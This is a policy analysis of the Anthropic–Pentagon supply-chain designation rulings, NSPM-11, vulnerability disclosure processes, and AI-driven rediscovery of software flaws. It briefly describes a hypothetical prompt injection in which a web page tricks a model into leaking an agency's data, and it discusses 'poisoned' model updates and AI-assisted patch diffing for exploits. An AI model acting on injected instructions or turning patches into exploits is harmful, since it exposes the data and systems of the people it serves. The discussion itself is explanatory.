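The memo also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, notes that media reports in the court record link the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

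### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product.

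Judge Rita Lin, in California, provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had failed to hear its side first and had no evidence that it was a saboteur. By then the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and now argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

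In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

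Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority found this enough to create a risk under FASCSA, even if the company could not change the model already installed.

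Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, it would not cover a company that states its limits openly and enforces them honestly. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

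The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They differ more sharply on motive, since Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority's reading of FASCSA is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer trains its own models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

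The section 3252 designation is now under a permanent injunction, while the FASCSA designation remains in force. Contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.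 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### How little of the dispute concerned hacking

The two sides did not disagree about offensive cyber operations. Lin's ruling lists as an undisputed fact that, by January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users permitted them, along with foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Under that policy, Cyber Command could have used Claude to attack a foreign network.

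The two exceptions might still affect some cyber work. An agent that sorts mail stolen from a foreign company will probably find messages from Americans, and at a large enough scale the sorting could resemble mass surveillance. An agent that breaks into a phone network to locate people for air strikes might count as part of lethal autonomous warfare. Whether the exceptions cover such cases would depend on the wording of the contract.

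An "any lawful use" term also changes who sets the limits on operations that nobody disputes. It leaves only the limits in statutes, presidential directives and the Pentagon's own legal reviews, not all of which outsiders can read. Government lawyers decide, at least at first, whether a secret operation is lawful. An agency that agrees to a supplier's limits also has an obligation to a party outside the government, though the supplier may never learn of a breach.

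### The NSA's use of Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defensive cyber security. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin's ruling cites news reports from about that time that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

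The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was adopting a new model from a company that its own department had formally declared a supply-chain risk. The six-month phase-out let agencies keep using old products, but it hardly explains why the NSA would start using a new one. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain its interest in working with a company it claimed to fear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as a sign that the fear was not genuine. But NSA officials may have seen a risk and accepted it because the model was so good at finding flaws.

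Mythos has reportedly also found flaws in classified systems. The report is plausible, because a British official has described models finding flaws in government systems far faster than people could, but it is weak evidence of how serious the flaws were. If the report is true, the NSA was using the model at least partly for defence. The NSA's access does not show whether it has used Mythos against foreign networks.

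Project Glasswing is labelled defensive, but that may not settle the question either. The label describes the programme's purpose, and the public record does not show which terms of use cover the NSA. If the NSA runs Mythos on its own network, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot see what NSA staff ask the model to do.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, NSPM-11, addressed the fear that Michael had described in March. It requires that no vendor be able to disable or alter an AI system without the government's approval. This changes little for a model installed on a classified network, because Anthropic could not do either there. It matters more when staff use a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could replace the model or close an account overnight, and an agency could lose its tool halfway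 through an operation.

The requirement may also slow down useful changes. Suppose a developer discovers that a hidden instruction in a web page can trick its model into leaking an agency's data. The developer trains a new version that resists the trick, but the agency has to test and approve that version before using it, and until then it runs a model with a known weakness. Approving security fixes in advance would help less here than with ordinary software, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a company patches a program. It has to replace the whole model, and the replacement may behave differently in ways unrelated to the fix.

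A ban on changing delivered systems also doesn't address the risk that persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority, which came from how Anthropic trains future versions. The ban cannot by itself make a company build the next model, or remove refusals that the model already had on delivery. Agencies can find such refusals through testing. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision.

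NSPM-11 also contains a contract termination clause. Ending a contract is milder than a supply-chain designation because it stops the government's own purchases without restricting what other contractors may buy. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end contracts lawfully. But the threat of termination is credible only if the agency can manage without the supplier. Cyber Command's plan to let operators switch freely between models strengthens that threat, though the NSA weakened it by adopting Mythos so soon after the designation.

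### What the developers' policies permit

Anthropic's terms are the clearest on state hacking because they explicitly permitted offensive cyber operations for Pentagon users. Private customers of the commercial model face stricter terms.

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". None of these limits mentions cyber operations. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so the second limit would not cover an agent that attacks a network if OpenAI uses "weapons systems" in the same way. The third limit could apply if an agent decided by itself to disable a power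 station, depending on what counts as high stakes.

Google's AI principles used to rule out weapons, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2025. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and refers to international law and human rights, but sets no separate rule for state hacking. Any such rule for a government customer would have to be in its contract.

OpenAI's limits on surveillance and weapons closely resemble the two exceptions that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon considers every such limit intolerable. The details may explain why it treated the companies differently, because a clause that forbids only what is already illegal doesn't restrict the government any further. In an internal memo cited in the California case, Amodei took roughly that view of OpenAI's deal and dismissed its agreed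 "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right without seeing the contracts.

### Restricted release as a form of policy

Developers can restrict who has access to a model as well as set usage policies that limit what customers may do with it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and kept it from the general public. OpenAI likewise reserves some cyber capabilities for users it has approved, through its trusted access and Daybreak programmes.

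Choosing who can use a model first affects matters that governments usually consider their own business, because early access gives countries as well as companies a head start on fixing flaws in their systems. Anthropic briefed senior American officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results, but governments without access had to rely on other people's accounts. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cyber security agency, so its staff in effect help decide which allies get assistance with their defences first.

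Developers choose first, but the White House can influence their choice through export controls and the voluntary review in Trump's June order. Smaller allies have no comparable influence over an American company, which partly explains their unease about limited access.

Restricting who receives a model is probably a stronger control on hacking than restricting how it may be used. Once a model is on a classified network, a ban on some kinds of operation depends on the customer's good faith, but a government that never receives the model cannot misuse it. But companies then have to judge in advance which governments and institutions deserve trust, and they have commercial reasons to favour large customers over, say, a small water utility with old equipment.

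### Elected officials or suppliers

The main argument for leaving these decisions to the government is accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

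The need for speed also supports the government's position. An operator who had to ask a company for an exception would face the kind of delay that the first Trump administration tried to remove in 2018. If a force used models from several developers, its lawyers would have to check every operation against each developer's limits.

The argument for supplier limits is strongest where they rest on technical knowledge. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A developer knows from its own tests how its model fails, and its warning that the model cannot choose targets reliably is comparable to a manufacturer's load limit on a crane. Military testers may disagree with the warning,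 but they would be unwise to ignore it.

Anthropic has a weaker claim to expertise on its surveillance exception. The company worries that Claude might collect too much, but its main objection is that the law has not kept up, and a developer knows no more about that than a legislator does. A company can still refuse to sell something for a purpose it objects to. Lin's ruling is consistent with that position, since it protects Anthropic from punishment for its public criticism while leaving the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

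Supporters of supplier limits can also argue that, because courts and voters see little of what cyber forces do, a company that can refuse adds a check from outside the government. In practice the check is unreliable, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. Companies may also relax their limits when a large contract is at stake. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations but refused to drop two.

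Congress could settle some of this by law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute would apply to every supplier, and elected representatives would write it. But a law based on Anthropic and OpenAI's published limits would mainly cover weapons and surveillance of Americans. Neither company has asked for a ban on offensive hacking by the American government, so Congress would have to decide for itself what an AI agent may do in a foreign network.

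## How do governments decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it?

A human operator or an AI agent may break into a foreign network using a zero-day, a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about. As long as an agency keeps the flaw secret for such operations, every copy of the software remains vulnerable, including those in the agency's own country. For example, if a foreign ministry and an American hospital use the same login device, an agency that keeps a flaw in the device secret to access the ministry's network also leaves the hospital exposed.

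The United States, Britain and Australia have each published their procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it. All three procedures favour disclosure by default but allow officials to override that default in secret.

### The American charter

The US government has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2010, but it did not publish the current rules until 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hacking tools that the government had lost and others later used in large attacks. Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter, the government discloses a flaw "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

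A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the maker knows about it or information about it is in the public domain. The process therefore does not cover old flaws that customers have failed to patch. It also leaves out badly configured devices and products designed without security features.

The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. Its members come from the White House budget office, the office of the director of national intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA serves as the secretariat, which circulates submissions, arranges discussions and keeps the records. The NSA also looks for flaws itself and is represented on the board through the Department of Defense.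 This arrangement is awkward because the NSA often wants to keep a flaw while managing the paperwork for the decision, although being the secretariat gives it no extra vote and few other agencies have the expertise to do the job.

The charter lists four groups of considerations. The defensive group covers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch. The second group covers the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether the agency could get the same result another way. The commercial and international groups cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter doesn't weight these considerations, so two boards could apply it faithfully to the same flaw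 and reach different decisions.

The board also has options between telling the maker and telling nobody. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allies through classified channels, or, without revealing the flaw, advise some organisations on how to protect themselves.

### One flaw from submission to decision

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that anyone can skip the password check on a login device. About 40,000 organisations use the device, including American hospitals and banks and a foreign ministry that the NSA wants to spy on. The agency submits the product's name, a description of the flaw and a recommendation to keep the flaw secret. The charter says to do this as soon as practicable but sets no specific deadline.

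The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. Homeland Security objects because of the hospitals, and the Treasury because of the banks. The two departments then have seven business days to agree with the NSA on what to do. The NSA offers to use the flaw only against the ministry, but the departments still want the maker to know, so the case goes to the board.

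At the meeting, Homeland Security points out that anyone can reach the device over the internet, so a criminal who found the flaw could attack thousands of organisations in a day. The NSA replies that it has no other source inside the ministry and that trade talks begin in three weeks. The board cannot reach a consensus, so it votes. A majority allows the NSA to keep the flaw on condition that the agency uses it only against the ministry, federal offices get advice on a safer configuration, and the board reviews the case again in three months.

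The Treasury could contest this preliminary decision, which would send it to the National Security Council. The Treasury chooses not to, so the decision becomes final. If every stage took the full time allowed and the board had just met when the talks failed, reaching a final decision would take about seven weeks.

Without the special condition, the board would review the flaw again every year until the government disclosed it, the public learned of it or someone otherwise dealt with it. In this case the trade talks end after three months, and the board votes to disclose. The NSA then tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. The hospitals and banks have been exposed throughout, and nobody tells them that officials made a decision about them.

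### What never reaches the board

The government learns of many flaws from outside sources. An allied agency may share a flaw on condition that it goes no further, or a broker may sell an exploit under a contract that bars the buyer from telling the software's maker about the flaw. The charter acknowledges that such agreements can limit the government's options for disclosure.

In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of a tool, without the technical details of how it worked.

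The exception has a reasonable purpose, since allies would share less if Washington passed their secrets to software companies. But it lets an agency avoid the presumption of disclosure by agreeing to a seller's terms. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the director of national intelligence must report to Congress's intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. The report is classified, and the public gets only an appendix.

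A different exemption favours disclosure. Flaws that come from security researchers or from the response to an attack need no review if the intention is to disclose them quickly. Flaws that companies send to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse seem to fit this description. But Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the announcement did not explain whether participants would share all flaws in the same way, or how long they would keep findings among themselves. Those details matter because the Pentagon helps manage Gold Eagle, along with the Treasury and CISA, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

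### Ninety percent, and 39

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, said the NSA had historically disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it found (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). The claim is plausible, because an agency that studies a lot of software will find many flaws it has no use for. But the figure doesn't show how long the NSA used the flaws before disclosing them, and it counts every flaw equally, although one retained flaw in Windows could put more people at risk than a hundred disclosed flaws in obscure products.

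Senator Ron Wyden published the first public count years later, after receiving it in the last days of the Biden administration. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years.

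The ten older cases in the count show that the government may later tell the maker about a flaw it first kept secret, as the charter intends. It is unclear from these cases whether the board had become more worried about the risk to the public or the agencies had finished using the flaws.

The count can't confirm the 90 percent figure, because the appendix does not give the number of flaws that officials reviewed or kept. Officials would have kept about three of that year's new submissions if they disclosed nine in ten, and 29 if they disclosed half. The charter's reason for disclosing flaws is that somebody will fix them, but ODNI could not report how many of the 39 flaws the software makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

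### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing software built into Windows. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and other NSA tools and offered them for sale. A commentator in Lawfare writes that the NSA learned what it had lost from the names of the tools in the auction, and then told Microsoft about the flaw.

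Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that copied itself between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

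The case shows that a flaw a state keeps secret can be stolen and used against the public. Estimates of how likely a rival is to find the same flaw independently don't account for this risk, because the thieves didn't have to find the flaw themselves. It also shows that the NSA could reverse its decision when circumstances changed, though it did so only after losing control of the tool.

This case is weaker evidence about the VEP itself. The public record does not establish that the board reviewed this flaw, and the 2017 charter did not exist when the NSA decided to keep the flaw secret. A single loss also cannot show how often agencies lose exploits.

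Defenders of retention can fairly point out that disclosure alone did not protect WannaCry's victims, most of whom had had two months to install the patch. But if Microsoft had heard about the flaw years earlier, many more machines would have had the fix by 2017, and new versions of Windows would not have contained the flaw.

### Britain and Australia

Britain published its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in November 2018. In its announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged that it and GCHQ do not disclose every flaw they find. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the independent body that oversees British surveillance powers, says in *The Equities Process* that the test is whether there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in keeping the flaw.

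A technical panel from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. The case then goes to the Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. Tech Monitor describes a third body, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, which advises on cases the board escalates. This gives the head of the defensive agency more influence than any comparable official has in the American process, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

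IPCO reported that the technical panel in the British process included experts from the Ministry of Defence, and other departments can join the Equity Board when necessary. SecurityWeek's criticism that the process involves only GCHQ and the NCSC is therefore a little too harsh. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by an industry group called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, made the more careful complaint that the process doesn't name the other departments that can join and that nearly everyone else involved works in intelligence.

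Britain's main advantage over the United States is that an outside body, IPCO, can watch the process and publish what it finds. After observing a board meeting in 2019, IPCO reported that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time. Suppose GCHQ holds 20 flaws and each has a 5 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands within a year. Each decision may look sensible, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one flaw falls into the wrong hands is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A board that considers one flaw at a time could easily miss this. Under the American charter, officials also judge flaws one by one.

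IPCO's oversight of the Equities Process has had a statutory basis since December 2022. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this oversight among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra funding. IPCO expected its funding to fall by about 4 percent in 2025/26 and warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

Australia followed in March 2019, when the Australian Signals Directorate published its *Responsible release principles*. Like the NSA, the directorate combines espionage and defence, and it also conducts offensive operations for the military. Technical experts consider a flaw first, and senior managers then review any recommendation to keep it. If the agency thinks that a malicious actor is likely to find and exploit the flaw, it commits to disclosing it. This is firmer than the American charter, which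 treats the same likelihood as one consideration among many, although the commitment depends on the agency's own estimate.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board from ten departments and agencies | GCHQ, through boards on which the NCSC has a leading role | The signals directorate's own experts and managers |
| Review of kept flaws | Every year | Within twelve months | Continuing |
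| Outside check | Classified report to congressional committees | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who receives a report on every decision |

Other European countries have dealt with the question partly through their courts. Dutch police who use an unknown flaw to hack a suspect must report it to the maker, and a prosecutor can delay the report only with a judge's permission. In June 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to protect people's computer systems. The court required rules for weighing the risk to the public against the needs of an investigation, but it did not require the authorities to report every flaw at once. Both examples concern police hacking, where a judge is usually involved anyway, so they don't show how Dutch or German intelligence agencies handle the flaws they find.

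### For and against keeping flaws

One argument for keeping a flaw is that it can let an agency reach targets it cannot reach by other means. Joyce wrote of "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", and IPCO gives preventing terrorist attacks and identifying child abusers as examples. Spying through a flaw can also be more selective than the alternatives. An agency that breaks into one suspect's phone collects less about other people than one that taps a cable. An agency that can do this also has less reason to ask phone companies to weaken encryption for all their customers.

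Governments can also sometimes use a flaw instead of a bomb. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, used four Windows zero-days, and its defenders regard it as an alternative to an air strike. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. It also had drawbacks, since it spread to many thousands of computers that had nothing to do with the centrifuges, and researchers who took it apart could see how it worked.

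Supporters of retention add that rivals will not disclose the flaws they find in return, and China requires companies to report flaws to its government. The commentator in Lawfare called the sensible policy "no unilateral disarmament, but mutual disarmament". Under this policy, an agency keeps a flaw while it believes that nobody else has it, and gets it fixed once that seems doubtful. This depends on the agency noticing that somebody else has found the flaw, which a careful spy will try to prevent.

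Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended combining offence and defence in one organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he called it naïve to think that Britain should disclose every flaw. He argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would hear about fewer of them. This is a good argument against splitting the agencies, but it has less force against a law requiring both to disclose.

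The case for disclosure is that when an agency keeps a flaw secret, it gets the intelligence while hospitals, companies and private citizens, including those of allied countries, bear the risk and have no say in the decision. The agency can also see what it would lose by disclosing, such as a source inside a ministry, much more clearly than an attack on strangers that might never happen. A default of disclosure corrects for this bias by making the agency justify keeping the flaw secret.

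Disclosure also has drawbacks. A patch shows skilled attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who is slow to install the fix. If the software has other flaws, fixing one may hardly slow a determined intruder. These drawbacks are a reason to help customers patch quickly, but they do little to justify leaving a dangerous flaw in widely used software for years.

Keeping a flaw secret is easiest to defend when few people outside the target use the product, the operation has a definite end, and the agency has no other way to reach the target. The Windows flaws used by Stuxnet met at most the last of these conditions. The published processes all allow officials to weigh such factors, but the public cannot check whether they do.

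### Whether anyone has changed the rules

The 2017 charter still appears to be the current public version of the American process in early December 2026. It put the cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process, but SecurityWeek noted that the coordinator's post had disappeared within about a year of the charter's release. A classified revision is possible, but in September 2026 Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) were still urging Washington, in *After the Flood*, to change the process because of the number of flaws that AI was about to uncover. Daniel knows the process well because he was cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama.

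The British and Australian descriptions of their processes do not mention any revision in 2025 or 2026 either, and the American charter still allows a year between reviews. Private bug-finders have moved faster. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Google and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that they would give software makers less time to fix the flaws the two companies report, partly because they no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for 90 days.

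## Does AI bug-finding weaken the case for keeping flaws secret?

An agency that keeps a software flaw secret takes the risk that someone else will find it. AI models increase that risk because they give software makers, criminals and rival states an inexpensive way to search the same programs. The size of the increase depends on how often separate searches find the same flaw, and the best data on this predate frontier models.

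### Rediscovery before AI

Researchers call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. If the software's maker rediscovers a government agency's secret flaw, it patches the flaw, which makes the public safer but ends the agency's access and so reduces what the agency gains from secrecy. If a criminal gang rediscovers it, secrecy does more harm to everyone else, because the agency may keep its access for months without knowing that the gang is using the same flaw against hospitals at home.

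Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year.

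When two people report the same flaw, the software maker usually marks the second report as a duplicate. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted the duplicates in makers' records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found again within a year.

The estimates probably differ because the studies counted different kinds of flaw. Many researchers compete for rewards by searching popular browsers, often with the same tools, so they are bound to find some of the same flaws. RAND studied flaws that specialists had selected and turned into working exploits. Those flaws are more like a government stockpile, but they all came from one source. Neither study could count cases where a foreign agency found a flaw and kept it secret, so both estimates may be too low.

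If outsiders find a constant share r of hidden flaws each year, the chance that they have found a particular flaw after t years is:

P(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^t

At RAND's rate, the chance of rediscovery is about 6 percent after one year and 16 percent after three. One can model faster searching by multiplying the hazard, which is the risk of discovery at any given moment. If the hazard is ten times higher, one year counts as ten in the formula, and the chance rises to about 44 percent after one year and 83 percent after three. The tenfold increase is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured the real one.

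| Annual rate before AI | Hazard unchanged: 1 year / 3 years | Hazard tripled: 1 year / 3 years | Hazard up tenfold: 1 year / 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% / 16% | 16% / 41% | 44% / 83% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low end) | 15% / 39% | 39% / 77% | 80% / 99% |

At the rate RAND estimated, outsiders would take about 12 years to find half the flaws in a stockpile. If they found flaws at ten times that rate, they would take 14 months.

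A constant rate was a simplification even before AI. RAND also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, whereas a steady 5.7 percent a year would imply about 17. AI makes the rate even less steady. A new model may find a batch of flaws in its first month and few more until the next model is released, and it will find the easy ones first. The flaws left in an old stockpile would then be harder to find than the formula assumes.

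### Duplicate discoveries in 2026

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a flaw that let customers of an online store get any item for free. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. An employee of the vendor said that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports arrive within days. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and kept it to themselves.

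Similarly, Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. A week earlier, another team had announced a different Linux flaw after a one-hour AI scan, and that announcement may have led more people to search Linux for flaws.

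Large companies see duplicates too. Ken Williams of Broadcom, an American chip and software company, told a forum in July that organisations may find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. CVE Program (2026), the record of that forum, lists duplicates among the main burdens on people who process reports. The gap of several months also shows how long a known flaw can wait for a fix.

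Criminals have started searching as well. In May, Google reported with high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that let them bypass two-factor authentication, according to *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from Xint, which sells AI bug-finding. Xint also reproduced several of Claude Mythos Preview's published discoveries, which is easier than finding them without knowing about them beforehand, and found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. This suggests that one model's search misses many flaws. Models also vary from run to run, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) notes that they won't always find the same flaws in the same code.

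These cases make it likely that rediscovery has become more common, but they don't show whether it has risen threefold or tenfold. Calculating a rate requires counting the flaws that only one person found, and people don't write about those. The online store's flaw was also probably much easier to find than the flaws an intelligence agency would hold for years. Software makers could repeat the 2017 duplicate count for 2026 from records they already have.

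An agency could test this more directly by running current commercial models on the software in which it holds secret flaws and counting how often the models find those flaws. If a model that anyone can rent finds a flaw in three runs out of ten, the flaw is unlikely to stay secret. If the models find nothing, the result is less informative, because it might not hold for the next model.

### More reports than repairs

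Most publicly known flaws get an identifier in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE manages and CISA oversees. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Their figures imply about 60,000 new entries over the eight months. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that the catalogue gained 48,171 entries in all of 2025, and that in February a leading industry body had forecast about 50,000 for all of 2026.

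People still process most of these reports. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August. By then GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, had issued more than 7,000 identifiers for flaws, which one of its staff believed to be a record. She said many AI-generated reports were wrong in the first four months of the year. Later reports were mostly valid, but the remaining errors were so convincing that "fixing" a doubtful flaw could be quicker than disproving it.

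The catalogue also omits much of what AI finds. Cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier, and one report can cover many discoveries. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Mozilla's statement that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, only three of which warranted their own entries.

Danger does not rise in proportion to the number of recorded flaws. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the July forum that the catalogue is growing mainly because people are getting better at finding and recording flaws. But the flaws that AI finds are more serious on average. Half of those that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers put this down largely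 to the choice of targets, since many programmes use AI to look for flaws in sensitive infrastructure.

Repair is much slower than discovery. Federal News Network's commentary said in June that software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos had found. That figure comes from a company with a product to sell, and Project Glasswing was only about two months old. But other evidence also suggests that repair is slow. Geller cites the security firm Mandiant, which said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told him that the group behind the government's disclosure platform has too few analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months.

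AI may help with repairs too. At the July forum, Chris Nims of the American bank Capital One said that about 80 percent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank that controls its own software can install such fixes continuously, but a hospital with a 15-year-old scanner may depend on a manufacturer that no longer supports it.

#### What attackers learn from a patch

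An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, find the changed lines and work out how to exploit the flaw on machines that still run the old version. This used to take experienced people days. Anand did it in 30 minutes with a language model, using security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites.

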